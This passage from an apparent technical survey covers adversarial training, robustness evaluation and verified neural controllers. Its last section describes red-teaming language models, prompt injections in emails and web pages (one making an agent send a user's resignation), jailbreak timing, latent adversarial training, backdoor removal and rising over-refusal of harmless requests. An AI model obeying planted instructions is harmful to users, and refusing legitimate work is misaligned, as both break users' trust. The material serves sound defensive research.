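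*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes the collapse to the narrow range of directions that a single step explores. Pan found that within 100 batches, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Pan then moved in a straight line from the running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. Along the way, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost about three quarters of its robustness. Undoing the damage would therefore barely reduce the training loss.

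*SORA* (2026) lists several families of remedies, including random starting points and adaptive step sizes. Random starts help, but not reliably. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the basic random-start method's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 5.33 points across three runs.

Pan's remedy relies on the running average of the weights, which stays robust through the collapse in some training methods. If accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best, the program resets the weights to this average. Two of four runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. The runs with resets had a mean robust accuracy of 50.45%, almost the same as PGD with weight averaging, and took about half the time.

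The result depends heavily on when the reset happens. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of ten led to 7.94%, because the average had already deteriorated by the time of the reset. The method also does not work for plain single-step training, where the average drifts along with the weights. Four runs are also limited evidence, since Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

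Starting from a pretrained network seems to reduce the risk of collapse. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), single-step training from scratch collapsed with changes of size 8, but training only small added modules in a pretrained network was stable for sizes below 16. The two tests used different architectures, which may explain some of the difference.

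The symptom is high or rising accuracy under the training attack while accuracy under a longer attack falls. The longer attack needs enough steps to expose the failure. Pan's collapsed network had 86% accuracy under three-step PGD, even though ten-step PGD defeated it.

### Robust accuracy that falls late in training

Training against a multi-step attack can fail more slowly, through *robust overfitting*. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then declined. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 56.8% to 48.6% under ten-step PGD. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

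The loss on attacked training images kept improving throughout, so it didn't reveal the problem. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal it either. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined test images on which the network was robust at the best checkpoint (saved copy of the network) but not at the last. The network still classified most of these images correctly when they were unaltered, but small changes now caused errors. It had apparently fitted noise in the training images and lost its safety margin on new ones.

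The standard remedy is to save checkpoints during training and keep the one with the highest robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies, including penalties on large weights and altered training images, and none worked better on its own. Adding unlabelled images produced a better network at some epochs, but results varied widely between epochs.

Choosing the best checkpoint also changed the ranking of methods. PGD training stopped at its best checkpoint had a robust error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% for TRADES, which had looked like a large advance. Rice and colleagues chose these checkpoints by their results on the test images, which makes the reported errors slightly too low. Pan and Yao avoid this by setting aside 1,000 training images to choose the checkpoint.

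Checkpoint selection is still necessary with newer training methods. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a reformulated objective that removes the late decline, but the network is only about as good as an ordinary one stopped early. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that Muon, a recent method for updating weights, speeds up the early stages of training but still leads to robust overfitting in several runs.

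### Gradients that hide failures

Training can also make failures harder to find without removing them. Attacks often follow the gradient of the *cross-entropy* loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. With two classes and a score gap g in favour of the correct one,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)),

and the size of the loss gradient is 1 − p times that of the gap's gradient. For g = 1, the factor 1 − p is 0.27. If every score is 200 times larger, the network makes exactly the same decisions, but the factor falls to about 10^(−87), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and never leaves its starting point.

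This can happen without anyone intending it. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) trained ordinary CIFAR-10 networks for a million updates. Late in training, the networks seemed to become robust to PGD, but when the researchers shrank the scores before attacking, the attack removed almost all of the networks' accuracy. Using 64-bit arithmetic only delayed the false robustness, because the scores kept growing. In smaller networks trained on handwritten digits, some robustness survived the stronger attacks.

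Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 how common hidden gradients were in published defences. Seven of the nine they examined depended on them, and new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not depend on them. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one.
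- An attack without access to gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds failures where a gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

Adversarial training is not immune. Pan's collapsed networks had hidden gradients, and *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that TRADES can produce them under some settings.

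Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to catch such cases without tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four of its attacks fail:

- The first is a version of PGD that follows the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and continues from the best point so far.
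- The second chooses its steps in the same way but follows a margin that does not depend on the scale of the scores. It runs against several wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack uses no gradients, so hidden gradients cannot stop it.

In its basic form, the scale-free margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 3 and the others score 2 and 0, the margin is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3. Multiplying every score by 200 does not change the result.

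Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published networks. All but two had lower robust accuracy than their original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it for its rankings. The organisers write in *RobustBench* that they also welcome attacks tailored to a particular defence, because designers could otherwise adapt their networks to AutoAttack alone.

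### Changes the training did not cover

Adversarial training protects a network against the kinds of change in S, and sometimes against little else. The repaired linear classifier, with weights (3.2, −0.2), still classifies (1, 1) correctly when each coordinate changes by up to 0.6. But lowering x1 alone by 1 gives the input (0, 1), which scores −0.2 and is misclassified, although the total change of 1 is smaller than the 1.2 reached when both coordinates change by 0.6.

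Mądry and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply for changes just above that size. Athalye and colleagues add that training only against changes bounded per pixel gives limited robustness to attacks bounded by a different measure of distance, such as the overall length of the change.

One remedy is to train on several kinds of change and count an image as robust only if the network withstands all of them. Separate scores can hide the problem, because a network that withstands one kind on 50% of images and another on 60% might withstand both on as few as 10%. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* therefore recommends choosing the checkpoint by this combined accuracy on held-out images. The combined accuracy still covers only the kinds of change that someone thought to include.

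### Current accuracy under attack

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.8% under 20-step PGD with changes of up to 8/255. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the figures for the most robust networks on RobustBench as of July 2026, all measured with AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Largest change per colour value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
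| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All three networks and the newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024. The ImageNet and CIFAR rows are not directly comparable, because the ImageNet attack could change each colour value by only half as much.

Leaderboard entries may use much larger networks and extra data, while Pan and Yao's benchmark allows only a ResNet-18 and the standard training images. The gap between 75% on the leaderboard and 50% in the benchmark therefore does not measure progress in training methods. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 entries use extra data, but only one of the 30 ImageNet entries does.

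Making a network robust still lowers its clean accuracy. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, and the leading robust ones are 5.9 and 12.2 points behind. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet network with an ordinary one of the same or the closest available design, the robust networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate.

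Robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper limit on the true value. On CIFAR-10, the leading network is known to fail on 24.72% of the test images. It misclassified 6.4% of the images without any attack, and AutoAttack found counterexamples for another 18.3%. AutoAttack's four attacks found no counterexamples for the remaining 75.28%, but a better attack might find some and lower the measured accuracy.

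A sound verifier gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, because every image it certifies is robust. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) describe a small digit-recognition network whose robust accuracy could be at most 48%. One verifier certified 22% of the images, and combining it with one that needs less compute raised the total to 36%, so the true value lies between 36% and 48%. Bunzel's figures have no lower limit, so they do not show how far below 75.28% the true value on CIFAR-10 might be.

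## Training with counterexamples and proving the result

Adversarial training produces a network that resisted an attack, but it doesn't prove that the network is robust. Engineers who need a proof can use the failures they find to guide training, then have a verifier check the final network. Researchers call this *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS). It resembles CEGAR, except that a counterexample changes the system instead of the model used in the proof. Most of this work concerns neural controllers, which are often small enough to verify.

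### A function that decreases along every run

A controller is stable around a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright, if every run that starts close enough to the target returns to it. A *Lyapunov function* V can prove this. It assigns each state a number, similar to energy, that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step within a region, and no run can leave that region, then every run that starts there converges to the target. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which runs converge to the target.

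For a machine that moves in steps, the usual condition is

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(state),

where κ is a small positive constant.

The condition is checked over only one step but covers runs of any length. For the earlier controller that halves the state x at every step, V = x² shrinks to a quarter of its value each time, which proves that every run converges to zero.

### The loop on a small machine

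For a controller and a Lyapunov function, the loop runs as follows:

1. Propose a controller and a function V.
2. Search for states that violate the condition.
3. Add those states to the training set, and train the controller and V together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search finds nothing.
5. Run a verifier. If it returns a violating state, go back to step 3.

In this example, a machine's state x becomes 2x + u at each step, where the command u must lie between −1 and 1. The controller computes −kx and clips it to that range. Let V = x² and κ = 0.1. With k = 0.5, the state 0.4 moves to 0.6, so V rises and 0.4 is a counterexample. If training raises k to 1.5, the state 0.4 moves to 0.2 instead, which fixes the failure.

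The next search finds x = 1.2, which moves to 1.4 even with the controller at its limit. Training cannot fix this failure, because the requirement is impossible to meet. The remedy is to require V to decrease only where it is below some threshold ρ. With ρ = 0.9, the condition covers states between about −0.95 and 0.95, and it holds for all of them. This range is nearly the largest possible, since no controller can bring this machine back from 1 or beyond.

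The threshold ρ also lets training satisfy the condition by making V large almost everywhere. The proof is then correct but useless, because almost no states have V below ρ. The training loss therefore needs a term that rewards a large region where V is below ρ.

### A proof in every round or one at the end

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) called a complete solver in every round. Their program trains on 500 or 1,000 states, and then dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints, searches the whole region for violations of the Lyapunov conditions. dReal never misses a violation, but because it tolerates small numerical errors, it may return a state that does not quite violate the conditions. These spurious counterexamples are harmless here because they only add training points. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar loop that also adds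 random points from around each counterexample, which helps the network learn faster.

For an inverted pendulum, the process took about 26 seconds and proved that the conditions hold for every state within a distance of 6 from the target, apart from a tiny ball around the target. Balancing a two-link robot took nearly two hours, and that proof covers only states within 0.5 of the target. The solver used 2% of the time on the pendulum and 7% on the robot, so frequent proofs added little to the running time on these systems. But the controllers were almost always linear, and the team had to relax the conditions slightly on the robot and on a model of a hovering aircraft because dReal had numerical problems.

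In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) moved the proof from inside the training loop to after training. In each round of training, PGD finds a large batch of violating states on a graphics processor, and the program trains on all the states collected so far. Once training ends, the verifier α,β-CROWN may need several attempts to find the largest ρ it can prove.

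The team also introduced the threshold condition described above. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a box of states and then certified the largest level set of V that fits inside the box. With that older condition, PGD kept finding counterexamples for a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone, no matter how long training ran. The newer condition can also certify a larger region for the same controller. For a simple system whose two coordinates shrink by 10% per step, the older method certifies a circle inside the box, while the newer one certifies the whole box, which has 27% more area.

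With these changes, the method could handle controllers that see only sensor readings, such as one for a quadrotor with a lidar (a laser distance sensor). A second network, called an observer, estimates the state from the readings, and the proof covers both networks. Training took 7 to 13 minutes on each of five systems. The proof took 33 seconds for a pendulum, 1.1 hours for the quadrotor and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor with lidar. Removing the prover from the training loop kept training short but left a long proof at the end for the larger systems.

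Yang, Dai and colleagues also found an error in an earlier method's proof for a six-variable aircraft model. The program should have checked every state whose largest coordinate was between 0.1 and 1 in size, but its code applied the lower limit to the smallest coordinate. It therefore skipped every state with any coordinate below 0.1 in size, including all those where the aircraft was nearly level. The skipped states make up about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶) of the box. After the developers corrected the code, training no longer succeeded on this model.

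### Calling the verifier when the attack runs dry

*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents Cersyve, a program that proves safety rather than stability. Cersyve learns a function that is negative on a set of states from which a given control policy should stay safe forever. The set is valid if it contains no unsafe states and no step under the policy leads out of it.

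After ordinary training, an attack searches for violations from 1,000 states at a time, and the program trains on the violations found. When the attack finds almost none, an exact solver checks the whole state space and sends any counterexample back to training.

Cersyve produced a verified function on all nine test tasks, which had two to six state variables. Five tasks needed one call to the solver, but a robot arm task needed 15. On 14 of those calls, the solver found a failure that the attack had missed. The process took only about 14 minutes after the initial training.

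Training on failures tends to shrink the safe set, because excluding a state is an easy way to stop it from violating the conditions. To counter this, the team added a penalty for leaving out safe states that enter the set in one step. The table shows what share of the truly safe states the verified set contained, estimated by simulating 100 steps from sampled states.

| Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
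|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0% | 40% |
| Pole on a cart | 1% | 40% |
| Robot dog | 66% | 87% |
| Quadrotor | 87% | 91% |

Without the penalty, the robot arm passed verification with an empty safe set.

A second penalty speeds up the proof by discouraging neighbouring states from activating different ReLUs, which reduces the number of linear pieces the solver has to consider. With this penalty, the final proof for the quadrotor task took 2.9 seconds, whereas the task exceeded its two-hour limit without any such measure.

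The solver can handle only piecewise linear functions, so the team replaced any nonlinear equations or safety limits with fitted neural networks. The proofs therefore cover the fitted models rather than the originals. They can still expose real mistakes, such as an earlier, unverified function for the robot dog that labelled a starting state safe even though the run from that state broke the safety limit.

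Later work keeps the loop but changes some of its parts. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) describes a program that alternates training and proof until it can guarantee a limit on the learned function's error everywhere, then uses that limit to compute guaranteed reachable sets. *PolarNet* (2026) presents a network design that gives V only one point where its slope is zero. In continuous time, the rate at which V falls depends on its slope, so V would not fall at any other flat point, and that point would be a counterexample. The design rules out these failures before training starts.

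### Repairing a trained network

Engineers can run the same loop on a network that already works well but violates a property. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, describe each round as an optimisation problem. The goal is to find weights that satisfy the property at every counterexample found so far and reduce the network's performance as little as possible, which can be measured by the training loss or by how far the weights move. A verifier then checks the new network and returns another counterexample if there is one.

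Nobody has proved that this loop always ends for neural networks. The answer depends on the model, the allowed inputs and the counterexamples:

| Setting | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons | yes |
| ReLU networks with a bounded set of inputs | unknown |
| ReLU networks with an unbounded set of inputs | no |
| Any counterexample allowed, instead of the worst one | no |

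The second row covers most practical properties, including local robustness and the ACAS Xu properties. Proofs from program synthesis, which uses a similar loop to generate code, do not apply to this case because they assume finitely many inputs.

The loop can run forever even for a model with one weight. Let f(x) = a·x for x between 0 and 1, with a = 2, and require f ≤ 1. The worst counterexample is x = 1, and the smallest repair there sets a = 1, which fixes the model in one round. But a verifier that stops at the first counterexample might return x = 2/3, where f is 4/3. The smallest repair there lowers a only to 1.5. If the verifier returns 0.8 next, a falls to 1.25, and then 8/9 lowers it to 1.125. If this pattern continues, the amount by which a exceeds 1 halves each round and never reaches zero.

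Repairing with a margin prevents this. If each repair lowers f to 0.9 at the counterexample, a falls by more than 10% per round, and the loop ends within seven rounds. The final a may be as low as 0.9, so the margin can reduce accuracy somewhat.

The theoretical problem did not appear in practice. On ACAS Xu networks and a digit classifier, Boetius and colleagues compared verifiers that stop at the first counterexample with verifiers that look for the worst one. Using the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of repair rounds, but finding them usually took more time than it saved, and stopping early gave consistently faster repairs. Fast falsifiers could save more time.

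The loop can fail in ways other than running forever, and Yang, Hu and colleagues list several for Cersyve. Training on new counterexamples may bring back old failures, the attack may keep missing failures that the solver finds, or the proof may time out.

Some methods avoid the loop and guarantee the repair over a stated region. Boetius and colleagues cite *decoupled networks*, which Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced in 2021. These networks use one copy of the weights to decide which ReLUs are active and another to compute the values. The repair changes one layer of the second copy, so the boundaries between the network's linear pieces do not move. A linear function takes its largest value on each piece at a corner, so a repair that satisfies the required bounds at a finite list of corners also satisfies them at the infinitely many other inputs in the region.

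The two-neuron network from the first section shows how this works. Give its neurons the output weights a and b:

f(x1, x2) = a · ReLU(x1 + x2) + b · ReLU(x1 − x2),

with both weights starting at 1, and require f ≤ 1.5 on the square. The linear pieces meet at (0, 0) and at the four corners of the square. The function equals 2a at (1, 1), 2b at (1, −1) and zero at the other three points. The requirement therefore holds everywhere if a and b are at most 0.75, and the smallest repair sets both to 0.75.

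This guarantee also has drawbacks. The repair lowers f(0.5, 0) from 1 to 0.75, although 1 was already allowed. The method works only for two-dimensional sets of inputs, because it has to find every linear piece, and the number of pieces grows quickly with the dimension.

### Training on bounds instead of failures

A network may still be hard to verify after training has removed every failure an attack can find. That training uses individual inputs and does nothing to tighten the bounds the verifier computes over whole regions. *Certified training* includes the verifier's calculation in the loss, computing a guaranteed upper limit on the worst violation in a region and adjusting the weights to lower it. This is possible because bound propagation consists of simple arithmetic, so the program can compute how the limit changes with each weight. The limit overestimates the inner maximum in the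 previous section's min-max objective, whereas an attack underestimates it.

Researchers developed certified training mainly for image classifiers, where each region is a small box around one image. A Lyapunov condition has to hold over a much larger region, and a single bound for all of it would be far too loose to guide training. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) solves this with CT-BaB, a method that divides the region into boxes during training and computes a bound for each. It halves any box where it cannot yet prove the condition, along the dimension that lowers the loss the most. For the quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million. By the end of training, bounds alone proved the condition on 95.6% of those boxes, and α,β-CROWN then finished the proof by splitting the rest further.

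The table compares CT-BaB with the attack-based method of Yang, Dai and colleagues. Region sizes are areas or volumes in each system's own units.

| System | State variables | Training, attacks | Proof, attacks | Region, attacks | Training, CT-BaB | Proof, CT-BaB | Region, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 min | 33 s | 239 | 1.7 min | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 12.4 min | 39 s | 18.3 | 3.3 min | 3.0 s | 20.8 |
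| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 7.3 min | 94 s | 6.3 | 11.8 min | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 3.3 | 1.5 h | 49 s | 54.4 |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

CT-BaB's proofs were faster and its certified regions larger than the attack-based method's on all five systems. Its total time was lower on only three, because training on millions of boxes is slow. On the quadrotor without lidar, it took about 1.5 hours in total, compared with 1.2 for the attack-based method. An engineer may still prefer CT-BaB there, since its certified region is 16 times as large.

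The volume ratios make the gains look larger than they are. The region for the quadrotor with lidar has 164 times the volume, but it has eight dimensions, so it is less than twice as wide in each direction. It still fills only about 0.1% of the box of states that the team considered.

The short proof times also depend on passing the training boxes to the verifier. When α,β-CROWN started from the undivided region, it took 144 seconds on the quadrotor instead of 49, and it did not finish the lidar version within 12 hours.

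In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues report a smaller gain on the quadrotor, where proofs were five times faster after certified training than after training on counterexamples. Better verifiers may narrow the gap further. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team says a new way of discarding parts of a problem can cut the time for Lyapunov proofs by more than half.

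CT-BaB has so far handled only systems with up to eight state variables. Shi and colleagues suggest that splitting on neurons instead of inputs might let it handle larger systems.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

Bounds are a demanding training target because they also penalise violations that cannot happen. In the earlier two-neuron network, with both output weights at 1, f never exceeds 2, so the network already meets the requirement f ≤ 3. But interval bounds give an upper limit of 4, so training on the bound alone lowers the output weights until the limit reaches 3. If the weights are equal, each is then 0.75 and the true maximum is 1.5. In a classifier, unnecessary changes like this can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

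Training on an attack alone would leave this network unchanged, because the attack finds no violation. In a larger network, it might also leave the bounds so loose that the verifier never finishes.

A mixed loss avoids both extremes by averaging the attack's value of 2 and the bound's value of 4. The result, 3, meets the requirement, so the weights stay the same. The average is not a guaranteed limit, but the verifier can still prove the property afterwards by splitting the square on the sign of x2, as an earlier section showed. Mixing therefore allows as much looseness in the network's bounds as the final verifier can remove.

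The best mixture depends on the size of the regions and the strength of the verifier. Larger regions usually make the bounds looser and the final proof harder, so the bound may need more weight in the loss, which would lower clean accuracy further. A stronger verifier allows more weight on the attack.

CT-BaB also includes a PGD term in its loss, with a weight of 0.0001 relative to the bounds. Shi and colleagues explain that this term helps training remove most counterexamples quickly, so that the bounds are needed mainly for making the network provable. It also discourages failures in boxes that the bounds have not yet proved.

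## Training language models on failures found by attackers

Developers of language models also search for failures, train on them and search again, but they have no verifier to finish the job. One round of the loop, often called red-teaming and retraining, goes as follows:

1. People or programs write conversations or tasks meant to make the model misbehave.
2. A judge, who may be a person or another model, labels which attempts succeeded.
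3. The developer trains the model to respond safely to those attempts.
4. The attackers start again on the retrained model.

### No agreed boundary and a fallible judge

An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers, each within a stated range, but a chatbot accepts any text. An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks such as browsing the web, also reads text written by strangers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails, calendar invites, shared documents and arbitrary web pages as places where an attack could appear, and calls the range of such places "effectively unbounded".

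Without a boundary, nobody can say what a proof would have to cover. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways training can fall short. The search around each training prompt may miss the worst case, as PGD sometimes does for images. The training prompts may also differ from those real attackers use, and a stronger search around the same prompts does not fix that. Some models that refuse an elaborate attack still answer the same request after it is translated or reworded in a simple way.

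Confirming a failure is also harder with language models. Rerunning a classifier shows whether a counterexample is real, but rerunning a conversation only produces another reply to judge. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and that the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless replies. It then flags 18 real failures and 49 harmless replies, for a reported attack success rate of 6.7%. If retraining cuts the real failures from 20 to 5, the reported rate falls only to 5.4%.

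In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) hand-checked the automatic judge that scored their attacks and estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful may have failed. Training on false alarms can teach a model to refuse harmless requests, and failures the judge misses never reach the training data.

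### Redwood's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) was an early controlled study from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. It used a task on which people could usually agree. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Letting an injury through counted as a catastrophic failure.

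The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of a story excerpt and a continuation. The team then added three kinds of attack in turn:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand, submitting one when they thought it described an injury and the classifier gave it an injury score below 5%.
- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased such snippets, which added 12,514 that the classifier had wrongly or rightly accepted.
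- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the score. This added 4,904.

At each stage the team removed one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one it added, so a larger training set cannot explain the results. Many of the reported failures were doubtful, as labellers marked only 46% of the handwritten training snippets and 62% of those made with the tool as injurious.

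| Classifier | Injuries missed in ordinary stories | Harmless continuations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% |
| With handwritten attacks | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases added | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% |
| With tool-assisted attacks added | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% |

The first classifier missed only about 0.08% of injuries, which left almost no room for improvement on this test. The rate was low largely because a strict threshold rejected any continuation with an injury score above roughly 0.2%. The threshold also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but the story generator could try again, and human raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. A chatbot that rejects a harmless question can't replace it with a different one.

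The time attackers needed to find a failure was more informative. With the tool, the contractors' average rose from 13 minutes for the first classifier to 26 minutes for the last. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. At 26 minutes each, one contractor could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

The remaining failures also seemed milder. The worst of ten sampled failures against the first classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst against the last classifier only hinted that somebody's father had died. But only one researcher rated the failures, and team members who attacked the classifier found more blatant injuries than the contractors had. The contractors' times may therefore overstate how long a skilled attacker would need.

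### Browser agents and planted instructions

A *prompt injection* is an instruction planted in something an agent reads, such as an email or web page, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. In one of OpenAI's tests, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation instead.

OpenAI found this attack with a language model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to attack its browser agent. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise its proposal several times before submitting it. OpenAI then trains the agent on the successful attacks, prioritizing those the agent currently fails to resist, and also uses them to improve monitoring and other safeguards. In December 2025, OpenAI released an agent trained this way to all users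 of its Atlas browser. The announcement gives no success rates from before or after the training. In it, OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Anthropic describes similar training for its Claude models, which receive a reward for recognising and refusing injections in simulated web pages. It does give success rates, measured with an attacker that gets 100 attempts in each test environment and adapts as it goes:

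| Model | Model alone | With earlier safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards, which include classifiers that scan incoming content, made a bigger difference than the choice of model. The models differ in much more than their injection training, so the table does not isolate the effect of that training. The rates are per attack. If each attack had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time. Attempts in the same environment are probably not independent, so the true figure could be much lower.

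Neither company reports how often the training makes an agent ignore legitimate instructions. An agent that ignored every instruction in an email would resist many injections, but it could not follow a colleague's emailed directions when the user asked it to.

The success rate of prompt injection attacks on Anthropic's models has fallen quickly. In an earlier preview of its browser extension, safeguards lowered the rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, but the software developer Willison (2025) still called that "catastrophic". By 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent found no successful attack in 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

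Attacks on chatbots have also become slower. The UK government reports that testers at its AI Security Institute (AISI) needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours for a model from a later generation. The time increased roughly 40-fold, compared with about twofold in the Redwood study, but this reflects all the developers' safeguards, not only retraining. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

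### Perturbing activations instead of text

Searching for attack text is slow because words are discrete, so a program can't change them by small amounts the way it can change a pixel's brightness. Inside a language model, however, words become lists of numbers called *activations*, which a program can shift slightly by following the gradient. *Latent adversarial training* uses these shifts in place of attack text.

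In the version by Sheshadri and colleagues, each training example has a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal. PGD searches for a limited shift in the activations that makes the harmful reply more likely. The method then trains the model to refuse even with the shift in place. To help keep the model useful, it also trains the model on ordinary conversations or penalizes it for drifting from the original model's answers to them.

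This method took about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training. A rival method that searches for attack text during training took about 6,600 times as much. On Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the success rate of a gradient-guided text attack fell from 19.7% to 0.9%. The success rate of attacks written by another language model fell from 8.9% to 3.3%. Llama-3-8B still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones.

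Hu and colleagues later tested the same approach with different attacks, including prompts from a *diffusion model*, a text generator that can start from a harmful reply and fill in a prompt likely to produce it. They also trained models on such prompts. The first four columns of the table give the share of 100 harmful requests for which an attack succeeded. The last column gives how often the models complied with requests in XSTest, which checks whether they refuse requests that only sound dangerous.

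| Training of Llama-3-8B | Gradient-guided text | Many random variations | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Shifted activations | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Shifted input numbers | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Diffusion prompts | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Diffusion prompts and shifted input numbers | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

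"Input numbers" are the numbers that represent each word before the first layer. Training on shifted activations stopped the random variations completely but barely affected the diffusion prompts. Training only on diffusion prompts had roughly the opposite effect. Training on both did much better overall, but that model had already seen diffusion prompts in training, so its 36% does not show how well it would resist a new kind of attack.

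The table also shows a much larger drop in compliance than the 99.8% suggests. On XSTest, whose requests are harder to tell from harmful ones, compliance fell by about a third. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a different set of borderline requests. Llama-3-8B wrongly refused 10% of these before training and between 27% and 38% after training with each of four existing methods. For a Mistral model, the rate rose only from 1.2% to between 3.3% and 4.7%. Because the increase varies by model, developers need to measure it on their own model with borderline requests.

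### Removing a fault or blocking known triggers

Researchers disagree about what such training changes. It may remove the mechanism that produces harmful replies, or it may only teach the model to refuse familiar kinds of attack. Success against the attacks used in training is consistent with both explanations.

The best evidence for removal comes from *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors and tried to remove them without using the triggers, knowing only roughly what the harmful replies looked like. A separate model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. For one backdoor, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 before training and −8.7 after ordinary training on preferred replies. Adding activation shifts to this training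 raised it to 2.7, close to the 4.3 that the model scored without the trigger. Because the training never used the trigger, its effect was clearly not limited to known triggers.

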